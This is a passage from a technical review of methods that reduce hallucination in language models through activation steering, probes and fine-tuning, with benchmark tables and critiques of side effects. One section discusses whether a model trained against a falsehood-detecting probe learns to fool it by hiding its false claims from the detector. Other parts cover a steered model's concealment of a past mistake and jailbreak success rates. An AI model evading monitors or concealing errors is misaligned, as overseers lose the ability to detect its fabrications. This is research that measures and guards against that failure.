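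The gate measures how much a question resembles the ones that needed correction in training. It finds the few directions along which those questions' activations vary most, then computes the share of the new activation's squared distance from their average that lies along those directions. If the new activation is 3 units from the average along those directions and 4 units at right angles to them, the share is 9/(9 + 16), or 36%. The push is at full strength when the share is above a threshold and fades quickly below it.

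| True replies on TruthfulQA | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| ITI | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| FineSteer | 62.4% | 54.3% |

Weng and colleagues report how truthful the answers are but not how informative, so some of the gain may come from the model declining to answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the question-specific vectors with one fixed vector reduced the score to 50.9%. They also tested BiPO, which learns a single vector. It made Qwen2.5-7B resist almost every attempt to get past its safety training but did not improve its truthfulness. Weng and colleagues conclude that one direction is enough to make a model refuse, whereas hallucinations have several causes that need different corrections.

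Their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Liao and colleagues, because the same Llama model gave true answers 69.5% of the time in one paper and 45.5% in the other, where GPT-4 judged the answers. ITI added 10.3 points in the first paper and 4.9 in the second.

The gate made little difference on TruthfulQA, where nearly every question is of the kind that triggers it. But on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 97% unmodified, 95% with FineSteer and 34% with the gate removed. However, the main tests of other abilities used steering vectors that defend against jailbreaks, and a vector for truthfulness might do less harm. The gate also distinguishes only between types of question, such as arithmetic problems and questions about popular myths. It doesn't detect when the model is about to make an error, so FineSteer still steers the model on factual questions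 it would have answered correctly.

Training on Llama-3-8B took 113 seconds. Generating each token took 40.43 milliseconds, compared with 40.38 with AlphaSteer. This comparison does not show how much time steering adds relative to an unsteered model.

### Steering towards confidence

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, dispense with examples of true and false answers. Their method, USteer, pushes the model towards whatever it is already inclined to write. At each of several upper layers, it reads off the most probable token as if that layer were the last and computes a confidence score:

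g = (w·z)² / ||z||²

where z is the activation after the usual rescaling and w is the list of numbers stored for that token. The score is high when the two point in similar directions. USteer then moves the activation a distance α in the direction that raises g fastest. The distance is the same at every step, so only the direction depends on the input.

For example, let w be (1, 0) for "Okello" and (0, 1) for "Dunne", and let z be (0.6, 0.8), so that "Dunne" leads by 0.8 to 0.6. Ignoring the rescaling, a step of 0.1 moves z to (0.52, 0.86), and the lead grows. USteer can correct an error only indirectly, such as when the right token already leads at one layer but later layers would have put another token ahead, or when a firmer choice of one word leads to better reasoning afterwards.

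Liu and colleagues tested it on two sets of commonsense questions and two sets of math problems. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after steering.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 54.1 | 58.5 → 63.3 | 34.2 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7 → 79.2 | 68.6 → 70.7 | 79.9 → 81.0 | 54.7 → 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.4 → 85.3 | 72.5 → 75.6 | 91.5 → 91.7 | 75.2 → 77.2 |
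| Qwen3-32B | 86.5 → 86.9 | 78.6 → 79.0 | 94.5 → 95.0 | 77.2 → 77.2 |

No result got worse, and generation slowed only slightly, from 12.5 to 12.8 milliseconds per token on the 1B model. But many of the gains amount to very few questions. Qwen3-32B's improvement on StrategyQA is one question out of 229. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error are too wide to show that the gains are statistically significant when the model always picks its most probable token. The gain on CommonsenseQA was clearer with random sampling. The 1B model, for instance, rose from 47.8% to 50.4% over five runs. Repeating the runs accounts for chance variation in the sampling, but not for variation due to which questions were chosen.

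Liu and colleagues concede that a model can be confidently wrong and that USteer will then make it more confident. They argue, however, that the method helps most where the model is least confident. For the 1B model, accuracy rose by 14.4 points on the least confident 5% of questions, by 6.7 points on the least confident quarter and by 2.6 points overall. These figures imply a gain of about 1.2 points on the other three quarters, so steering does not seem to turn many confident correct answers into wrong ones.

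This reply doesn't settle the matter, because accuracy stays the same when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. That added confidence would harm methods that use doubt as a warning, such as Kalai and colleagues' filter, which abstains when two answers disagree. USteer weakens that warning. At one sampling setting, it reduced the average number of different answers in five attempts from 2.15 to 1.96. Part of this drop reflects more correct answers, but a wrong answer that the model repeats would pass the filter.

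Low confidence can also be appropriate. A push towards the leading option can help with a reasoning problem, where the model may have all the information it needs and still be uncertain. But if the model doesn't know someone's birthday, it has no good basis for choosing a date. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and a push towards confidence might have made it give the same wrong date three times. Liu and colleagues' four tests can't show whether this happens, because none of them gives credit for abstaining.

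The reason for the gains is also uncertain. If USteer works because confidence tracks correctness, it should help most where that link is strongest. For the 1B model, the confidence score predicted correct answers well on GSM8K (an AUROC of 0.749 at the last layer) but hardly at all on StrategyQA (0.523). Yet accuracy rose by 4.8 points on StrategyQA and only 2.1 on GSM8K. With 229 StrategyQA questions, this could be chance.

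### Steering compared with prompting

The easiest alternative is to change the prompt. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the prompt, in this case TruthfulQA questions with truthful answers. Li and colleagues compared this with ITI on LLaMA-7B, allowing each method to use 5% of the benchmark's questions. Liao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama-3-8B. Selective error is calculated as before.

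| Model and method | Combined score | True | Informative | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, unmodified | 30.5% | 31.6% | 96.5% | 70.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 100% | 50.5% |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 88.6% | 57.5% |
| Both together | 51.4% | 53.5% | 96.1% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, unmodified | 62.0% | 69.5% | 89.2% | 34.2% |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.4% | 67.4% | 98.4% | 33.1% |
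| ITI | 69.0% | 79.8% | 86.4% | 23.4% |
| Query-Routed Activation Editing | 85.1% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 10.9% |

On the older model, prompting was better than ITI because it produced as many true replies without making any of them less informative. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the combined score by about two points, but the share of replies that were both true and informative stayed at about half. In effect, ITI turned roughly four false replies in a hundred into abstentions.

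The order changes on Llama-3-8B, a more capable model already trained to follow instructions. Few-shot prompting made it answer more questions but hardly more accurately. ITI reduced selective error by about 11 points, and the question-specific method by 23. More training data explains some of the question-specific method's lead, but probably not all. With only 10% of the data, it scored 48.7% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 41.4% for few-shot prompting.

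TruthfulQA is an unusual test because most of its questions have a popular wrong answer. Both the worked examples and the steering vectors may therefore teach a model to distrust popular answers, which would help little with a question about an obscure harbour master. Worked examples are also only one kind of prompt. A plain instruction to decline when unsure would be a closer alternative to steering, but the table doesn't include one.

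With hospital records, too, one more sentence in the prompt might produce some of the improvement over the unsteered model. Tripathi and colleagues gave their models a two-sentence system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, and deliberately did no further prompt engineering. The prompt told the model to use the patient record but not what to do when a user contradicts the record. This doubt applies less to USteer, because Liu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt both with and without steering. Its gains, where they are real, are therefore in addition to those from prompting.

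A long prompt takes up space in the context window and adds computation to every conversation, whereas a fixed steering vector takes almost none of either. But anyone can write a prompt, while steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to customers who use their models over the internet.

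## Training the change into the model's weights

Training the effect of steering into the weights produces an ordinary model that any standard program can run without monitoring or editing its activations. This saves little computation compared with adding a fixed vector, but more compared with methods that check and rewrite the text.

Training may also do less damage than a fixed vector, because a trained layer can learn to respond differently to known and unknown questions. However, nobody can switch the change off for a single token, which could be a problem for a novelist who wants the model to invent a character.

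### CASAL: learning to imitate a steered model

The most direct approach is to steer the model, record the steered activations, and train the model to produce them without steering. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) do this in three steps in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*. They presented CASAL, short for Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

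1. Find out what the model knows. The model answers each training question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. The rest play no part.
2. Compute the targets. Let a be the activation at one chosen layer at the last token of the question, and let v be the average activation for unknown questions minus the average for known ones. The target is a + αv for an unknown question and a − αv for a known one.
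3. Train. Copy part of that layer, adjust its weights to minimise the squared distance between its output and the targets, and put the new weights back into the model.

The squared distance explains how a trained layer can spare correct answers. Give the two sets of questions equal weight, and suppose that a share p of the questions that look a certain way to the layer are unknown. The output with the smallest average squared distance is then the average target:

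a + (2p − 1)αv

If p is 0.9, the layer pushes towards abstention at 80% of full strength. At 0.5 it doesn't push at all, and at 0.1 it pushes just as hard towards answering. An ideally flexible layer would therefore act as its own gate, adjusting its strength to how clearly the question looks unknown. The main difference from contrastive activation addition is that the latter adds the same vector every time. Yang and colleagues found that the two methods reduced wrong answers to unknown questions about equally, but contrastive activation addition also made the model worse at questions it had known.

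The table shows results on new questions. For TriviaQA, the training questions came from Wikipedia and the test questions from the wider web. PopQA covers subjects of varying popularity. WorldCuisines contains photographs of dishes, which were given to a version of Qwen that can process images.

| Unmodified → CASAL | Wrong answers to unknown questions | Refusals of known questions | Accuracy on known questions |
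|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| PopQA | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
| WorldCuisines | 72.4% → 33.3% | 13.9% → 25.4% | 76.7% → 90.4% |

Yang and colleagues summarise the reduction in hallucination as roughly 30–40%, but in these three tests it is 18, 51 and 39 percentage points. Their claim that known questions were unharmed is too generous. In another set of runs, accuracy on known questions held up on TriviaQA, at 95.3%, but fell again on PopQA, to 85.1%.

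For PopQA, the refusal rate and accuracy on known questions add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy presumably covers only the questions the model tried to answer. If so, the model gave wrong answers to about 7% of all known questions before training and about 13% afterwards. CASAL therefore greatly reduced fabrication on unknown questions but somewhat increased errors on known ones.

The overall effect is still clearly good. On a test with equal numbers of known and unknown PopQA questions, assuming the model never gets an unknown one right, coverage falls from about 78% to 52% and selective error from about 52% to 35%. Abstaining at random would have left selective error at 52%. The gain would probably be smaller in real use, because CASAL's tests leave out questions the model gets right about half the time, which are the hardest to sort into known and unknown.

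Ordinary fine-tuning can produce similar behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained on the same known and unknown questions with three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers; direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. On PopQA, the resulting models answered between 24.0% and 24.9% of unknown questions wrongly, barely more than CASAL's 23.4%. Like CASAL, these methods also lowered accuracy on known questions, so that loss seems to come from teaching the model to abstain, not from using activations.

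CASAL needs less data and computation than the other methods. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the others trained on 12,800. It also used about one thirtieth of the computation per token of LoRA, a common way to reduce the computation of fine-tuning by training only small add-on matrices. The other methods run the whole model to produce an output, then work backwards from that output to the weights. CASAL compares activations at one layer and one token, so its computation doesn't grow with the model's depth or the answer's length. The comparison excludes generating the ten answers per question in the first step, but the other methods need the same labels.

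General abilities hardly changed. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, stayed at 68.0%. GSM8K went from 77.5% to 77.0%, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, went from 33.3% to 33.2%. Both changes are within the margins of error.

These tests matter more than usual because training constrains the layer only at the last token of a question, but the new weights act on every token the model reads or writes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested long answers, where a fabrication may begin hundreds of tokens after the question. They also haven't tested reasoning models systematically.

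They report that activations for known and unknown questions moved further apart during training and that wrong answers decreased as the gap grew (R² = 0.945), which they take as evidence that the model has learned the limits of its knowledge. But the method sets the training targets further apart, so any successful training run would show this. The separation could still reflect how familiar the subject is, as with the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. TruthfulQA would be a harder test, because its risky questions are hard to recognise before the model begins to answer.

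### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Fine-tuning can also cause fabrication, and a different use of steering is meant to prevent this. It uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a trait such as sycophancy or hallucination, built from only a written description of the trait. An automated pipeline writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait and has the model answer questions under both kinds. The vector is the average activation when the model shows the trait minus the average when it does not. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one then keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best.

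Because the model is following an instruction to make things up, the resulting vector may represent willingness to invent more than lack of knowledge. That would make it closer to over-compliance than to what CASAL detects.

Run-time steering subtracts the vector while the model writes, and preventative steering adds it during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A toy example shows how pushing a model towards hallucination during training can prevent it afterwards. Suppose a single number measures the trait, the model starts at 1, and fitting the training data requires 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 3. If the vector supplies 2 during training, the total is already 3, so training leaves the weights unchanged and the model returns to 1 once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 3, the weights must produce 0 to keep the total at 3, and the finished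 model shows less of the trait than the original.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two uses while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 wordings. They suspected this would encourage fabrication. The model's earlier training supports neither a new fact nor an invented one, so learning new facts may teach it to state things it has no grounds for.

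Training raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Chen and Arditi increased each kind of steering until the hallucination score returned to its original level, about 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. With run-time subtraction, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, and MMLU accuracy also fell substantially. With preventative steering, accuracy on the new facts was 79%, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. The comparison is fair because both methods reached the same hallucination score, and preventative steering clearly did better. However, the score is based on only 20 questions, with ten answers to each.

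Preventative steering still lowered the score on the new facts by 14 points, as one would expect if learning a fact and learning to fabricate involve some of the same weight changes. The new facts are also a better test of side effects than MMLU. MMLU's multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers, so a model could do well on them even after becoming too cautious to state facts in its own words.

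Chen and Arditi also fine-tuned the model on sound medical answers and on text it had generated. Neither dataset caused hallucination. Adding the vector during this training lowered the hallucination score from its ordinary level to about zero, as expected from the toy example. MMLU scores barely changed. They did not report whether the model had also stopped answering questions it could previously answer correctly.

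Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, which the earlier work had not checked. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination or sycophancy, adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table compares strength 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning, with strength 3. "Harmful replies" is the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, and "trait left" is how strongly the model still shows the trait at strength 3.

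| | Hallucination: harmful replies | Trait left | Sycophancy: harmful replies | Trait left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the fall in harmful replies came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still showed hallucination at over 96%. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied across other safety tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, while the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement.

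None of this showed up in MMLU scores, which varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength increased. Across both traits, scores ranged from 69.6% to 70.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, 58.0% to 62.9% on Llama, and 74.7% to 76.2% on Qwen2.5-14B. A stable score on this general-knowledge test is therefore poor evidence that a model's refusals are intact.

The drop in harmful replies partly reflects a high starting point, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to damage refusals badly by itself. At strength 0, Llama gave harmful replies to 61% of the requests after training on these data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector may largely be preventing this damage. They didn't measure whether the models also refused more harmless requests, which would offset part of the improvement.

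Tang and colleagues' audit found only a weak effect on hallucination itself, while Chen and Arditi needed a strength of only 1.25 to bring the score back to normal. The results are hard to compare because Chen and Arditi added the vector at every layer, Tang and colleagues added it at one, and the training data differed. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how well the method can suppress hallucination. Each of its results also comes from a single run, so the small sycophancy effects could be noise, though the falls of 39 to 85 points almost certainly aren't.

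Preventative steering has also worked reasonably well against other traits. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared it with several other methods in nine experiments on sycophancy, hate speech and similar problems, but not fabrication, and found it among the better existing methods. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly generally taught less of the wanted one, the same tradeoff Chen and Arditi saw with new facts. The paper's own method, which replaces the vector with a small removable set of weights that already produces the bad behaviour, balanced the two somewhat better on average, although the margins of error were wide.

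### Probes as a source of reward

CASAL and preventative steering both rely on adding a vector. A third approach, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards, uses activations only to judge what the model has written. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Features as Rewards*. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many replies, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. This works well for arithmetic, where a program can check the answer immediately, but a biography may contain dozens of claims that each need a web search. Prasad and colleagues therefore run the searches once and use the results to train probes, which then supply the rewards.

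1. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, writes long answers to about 20,000 factual prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the checkable claims and looks them up. Of nearly five million claims, it found 23% unsupported.
2. Four probes learn to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. One locates claims and one estimates whether each is false. The other two grade attempts to deal with a false claim, either by correcting it or by retracting it.
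3. During training, whenever the second probe puts the chance of a false claim at 0.7 or more, the model has to decide in a separate prompt whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and write a suitable continuation.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the continuation, and the matching probe turns the copy's activations into a reward. Vague or garbled text earns nothing or a small penalty.

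Retracting is much easier than correcting, because a correction requires the missing fact. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions withdrew the right claim, but only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. To stop the model from retracting everything, Prasad and colleagues limit the reward for a retraction to about two thirds of the reward for a correction.

The headline result is that hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 new prompts. This figure requires more than the trained model. The probes have to keep running while the model writes, and the program has to insert corrections and retractions into the text, choosing each from 32 candidates. Published counts, averaged over three random seeds, show where the reduction comes from:

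| | Unsupported claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
| Not counting claims that these resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

Training alone therefore reduces unsupported claims by only 10%. Someone who downloaded the weights and ran them normally would still get about 16 unsupported claims in a long answer. The model makes about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so the reduction doesn't come from making fewer claims overall.

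The largest part of the reduction, 35 points, comes from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that follows. An early error can't lead to later ones if the model has just withdrawn it, and Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* suggests that seeing its own corrections may also make the model more careful generally. With the same probes and insertions, the untrained Gemma's hallucinations also fall by about 31%, so training adds roughly 27 points to the reduction.

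Simply fine-tuning the model on the graded corrections and retractions was less effective. It reduced fabrication by 39% in total with insertions, but without them the model fabricated as much as before. Prasad and colleagues ran this comparison with only one seed, but the difference is large. Choosing from 32 candidates adds little after reinforcement learning. With a single attempt, the published counts give a reduction of about 57%.

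The 58% counted as resolved also includes claims that the text states and then takes back, usually with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. This is an improvement, but readers still see quite a few false statements, corrections and retractions.

The method also makes the model abandon some true claims. About 15% of the claims the probe flags are true. The untrained model maintained roughly a third of these, but the trained model corrects or retracts nearly all of them, about one per answer, because training never rewards maintaining a claim. Prasad and colleagues subtract these cases from the total, so the 58% already accounts for them.

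Prasad and colleagues found that this ruined about 3% of answers. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real American case, the model made a valid correction but later denied knowing of any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

The trained model did about as well as the original on most of ten standard tests:

| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
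| MMLU | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| GPQA | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 55.4% | 55.2% |

The other five tests changed by less than half a point. The two-point drop on MMLU is probably not chance, since the test has about 14,000 questions, though Prasad and colleagues describe performance as similar on all the tests. The test set-up also seems to understate the model's ability. Google reports 83.8% on MATH for the same Gemma model, compared with 23.3% here. If most of that gap comes from failures to extract the model's answers from its output, those failures could also hide damage to its mathematics.

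Using probes made the training affordable. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. Neither figure includes the cost of labelling the five million claims.

### Whether the model learns to fool the probe

Many researchers object to training a model against a probe. A probe that detects false claims is useful because the model hasn't been trained to evade it. Once the probe's score affects training, the score can improve because the model becomes more truthful or because it represents falsehoods in a way the probe doesn't recognise. The second outcome is worse than no training, since the model still fabricates and the probe no longer detects it.

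Prasad and colleagues' main safeguard is to base the reward on how a frozen copy of the original Gemma represents the new text. The model being trained can therefore affect the reward only through the words it writes, not by changing its own activations. This blocks the most direct form of evasion, but the model could still be rewarded for text that the frozen copy wrongly represents as a good correction, for instance because the text is specific and confident.

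Evidence from Prasad and colleagues suggests that the model didn't, to any great extent, learn to score well on the probes without resolving the claims they flagged. Gemini, which checks facts on the web and isn't part of the reward, graded the model as resolving 17% of correctly flagged claims before training and 52% afterwards. If the model had mainly learned to score well on the probes, its Gemini grades should not have improved so much. However, Gemini also produced the labels used to train the probes, so the model could have learned to exploit mistakes that Gemini and the probes share. The researchers did extensive manual checks to guard against this.

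Goodfire also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The model wrote 32 candidates for each flagged claim, and the probes chose the best. This resolved about 55% of the claims, whether the probes read the trained model's activations or those of the frozen copy. Goodfire takes this as a sign that it was far easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

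However, the same counts suggest that the probes were somewhat less useful after training. Choosing from 32 candidates raised the original model's success by about 14 points but the trained model's by only three. The candidates may have become more alike, or training may have left little that the probes could distinguish. With corrections inserted, the probe for false claims caught 62% of them in the original model's output and 56% in the trained model's. This drop could reflect mild evasion, or the remaining errors could be harder to detect.

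More importantly, the experiment doesn't test the objection in its strongest form. The reward came from the probes that grade corrections and retractions, while the probe that detects false claims only selected which claims the model had to reconsider. Nothing rewarded the model for not triggering that probe. Adding such a reward would be the obvious way to increase the 10% reduction from training alone, but it also seems the most likely to lead to evasion.

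Prasad and colleagues trained the model for 360 steps and acknowledge that longer training might change the result. A harder test would reward the model directly for scoring low on the detector and continue training for much longer. A fact-checker that had no part in training the probes would count the false claims. If the detector flagged fewer claims but the number of false claims didn't fall, the model would have learned to evade the detector.

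## What else changes when a model is steered

Most of the methods described so far left scores on MMLU or a similar benchmark almost unchanged. This is weak support for the fourth premise, that the model's other abilities survive, because the audit of preventative steering found large changes in refusals even though MMLU scores barely moved. Several studies from 2026 looked for side effects that a general-knowledge test would miss, such as changes in closely related behaviour, in long conversations and in how a model handles a misleading document.

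### Following the wrong document

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) check for three kinds of side effect. They measure general ability using fluency, MMLU and GSM8K. They also check whether the edit changes closely related behaviour that it should leave alone. Finally, they test robustness by checking whether that related behaviour still holds up when the input is harder or misleading.

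They applied these checks to models steered to follow a supplied passage that contradicts what the model remembers. For example, the question might be who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. Arkansas won, but the passage names Duke, so a faithful model answers "Duke". The related ability is answering "Arkansas" without a passage. To test robustness, they supplied a distractor, such as a passage stating that Kentucky won in 1996, which is on the same subject but doesn't answer the question. The correct answer is then still "Arkansas".

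The experiments tested five steering methods on four chat models with about 2 to 8 billion weights. Four of the methods add a vector, which comes from the difference between two averages, from a probe, from training the vector to make good answers more probable, or from combining the probe with training. The fifth removes a direction from the activations after adjusting that direction to spare the related behaviour. Goyal and Daumé also included questions without a passage in the training examples, to protect what the models remembered.

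The table shows accuracy before steering and the range across the five methods afterwards.

| Model | Follows the altered passage | Correct with no passage | Correct with a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52–57% | 49% → 43–52% | 46% → 21–25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% → 76–82% | 42% → 39–47% | 25% → 1–8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 60–67% | 32% → 25–32% | 22% → 4–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 63–69% | 18% → 14–20% | 14% → 1–4% |

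Steering made the model more faithful to the altered passage in all 20 combinations of model and method, and accuracy without a passage changed by at most seven points. But all 20 also did worse with a distractor, and three of the four models then gave almost no correct answers. MMLU and GSM8K scores mostly stayed about the same. The main exception was the directly trained vector on Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered MMLU by 27 points and GSM8K by 17. Gemma's GSM8K score was already zero, mostly because the model didn't follow the required answer format, so steering couldn't lower it.

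This is probably because the vector makes the model rely on the passage but doesn't make it check whether the passage answers the question. Every passage in the training examples did answer the question, so relying on it was always right. Goyal and Daumé counted only matches with the original answer, so their figures don't show how often the models answered "Kentucky" rather than making some other mistake. In the harbour case, the equivalent distractor would be an article about the harbour master of a neighbouring port, which a search engine could easily return.

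They found a similar pattern when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, which weakened the models' safety under adversarial prompts.

### Long replies and conversations

A multiple-choice question takes only a token or so to answer, so it can't reveal damage that builds up over a long reply. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards various personality traits and found that the model's text could become incoherent before its score on an instruction-following test fell. Changes in knowledge scores and perplexity didn't predict the breakdown either.

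*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of steering over whole conversations with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the honesty test, the system prompt includes a description of a mistake the model made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and an instruction to deflect questions about it. Steering is meant to make the model admit the mistake. This differs from fabrication because the truth is in the prompt, but the side effects are relevant to any method that adds vectors.

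They compared three ways of using the same honesty direction, the unit vector v. Let ρ be a token's reading along v, and m the boundary between honest and dishonest readings.

- The fixed method adds αv to every token.
- The target method acts only when ρ is below m, and moves the reading to a chosen value s.
- The mirror method also acts only when ρ is below m, but adds 2α(m − ρ)v, so the push grows with the distance from the boundary.

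Suppose m is 0, s is 5 and α is 1. Both the target and mirror methods move a token with a reading of −5 by 10. The target method moves a harmless token with a reading of −0.2 by 5.2, while the mirror method moves it by only 0.4.

On Llama, activations for ordinary benchmark questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method steered text that needed no correction and weakened the model's abilities. The mirror method preserved abilities best. The fixed vector lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of chat quality, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, even at the strengths that Herbster and colleagues chose as best. All three methods restored much of the model's honesty, so the gated methods avoided damage without losing much of the benefit.

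The methods differed more in longer conversations. Over five turns about a concealed mistake, all three kept coherence scores close to those of an honest, unsteered model, but the fixed vector made the model repeat itself the most. The coherence score rated grammar, structure and fluency, and did not reflect this repetition. Herbster and colleagues detected it by counting sentences that closely resembled earlier ones and four-token sequences that had already appeared. They used unsteered conversations as the baseline because those also become more repetitive as they go on.

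In another test, Herbster and colleagues steered models towards compassion in ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. The fixed vector also reduced coherence over time, while the gated methods did not. These results are more informative than the coherence scores for single replies, because the researchers had picked settings that kept at least 90% of the baseline coherence in them.

### How much steering a loss budget allows

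Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, limited how much accuracy a model could lose and looked for the strongest useful edit within those limits. The study used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations.

The budgets allowed accuracy to fall by up to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three protected tests: MMLU, the science questions in ARC-Challenge and the commonsense questions in HellaSwag. A steering strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the budget on all three. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions.

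| Budget | Combinations with a usable strength | Still effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The low success rate under the one-point limit on accuracy loss comes mostly from the accuracy requirement, since 23 of the 24 edits still changed the intended behaviour. But some of the edits that failed may have been harmless. Suppose an edit changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy hasn't really fallen, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about one point below the measured change, so the edit fails the accuracy requirement about half the time. Raj acknowledges that chance may explain some of the failures.

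The damage was larger outside the protected tests. With the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Each GSM8K result used only 64 problems, so only 14 of the 56 drops were clear on their own. Even so, the average suggests that steering harms multi-step arithmetic more than picking an answer from a list, possibly because an error in an early step carries over into later ones.

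Raj also tested whether any vector of similar size would have changed the target behaviour. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 points. Three controls had almost no effect: random vectors of the same length, vectors from examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The intended effect therefore depends on the vector's direction. It is unclear whether the damage also depends on direction, because Raj did not report how the random vectors affected GSM8K or the protected tests.

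The hallucination vector made models less likely to choose a fabricated answer from two options, but this effect largely disappeared when they wrote their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the open-ended replies from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more hallucination. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. There were only 24 prompts per model, and no human checked the ratings, so the small increase could be noise. Steering towards hallucination also made Llama 3.1 write without stopping on five prompts. Raj excluded these from the ratings, so the averages leave out some of the worst failures.

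### Why a shared direction can do damage

Different abilities may depend on some of the same directions in a model's activations. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in *DecodeShare*. They ran models on several kinds of task and recorded the activations at one layer for each token the model wrote. They found the directions along which these activations varied most and kept those that accounted for at least 0.1% of the variation in every task. They then removed the part of each activation along these shared directions.

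Shao and colleagues removed 48 shared directions and found that accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell by an average of 19.5 points, to near the level of guessing on every test. On QASC, a science test with eight options per question, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 13.7%. Removing 48 random directions, or 48 directions found from activations at the end of the prompt, had almost no effect. Accuracy also stayed near normal when they removed other directions that made up as much of the activation as the shared ones.

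A steering vector can disturb these shared directions without anyone intending it. Shao and colleagues measured this with

overlap = ||part of v along the shared directions|| / ||v||

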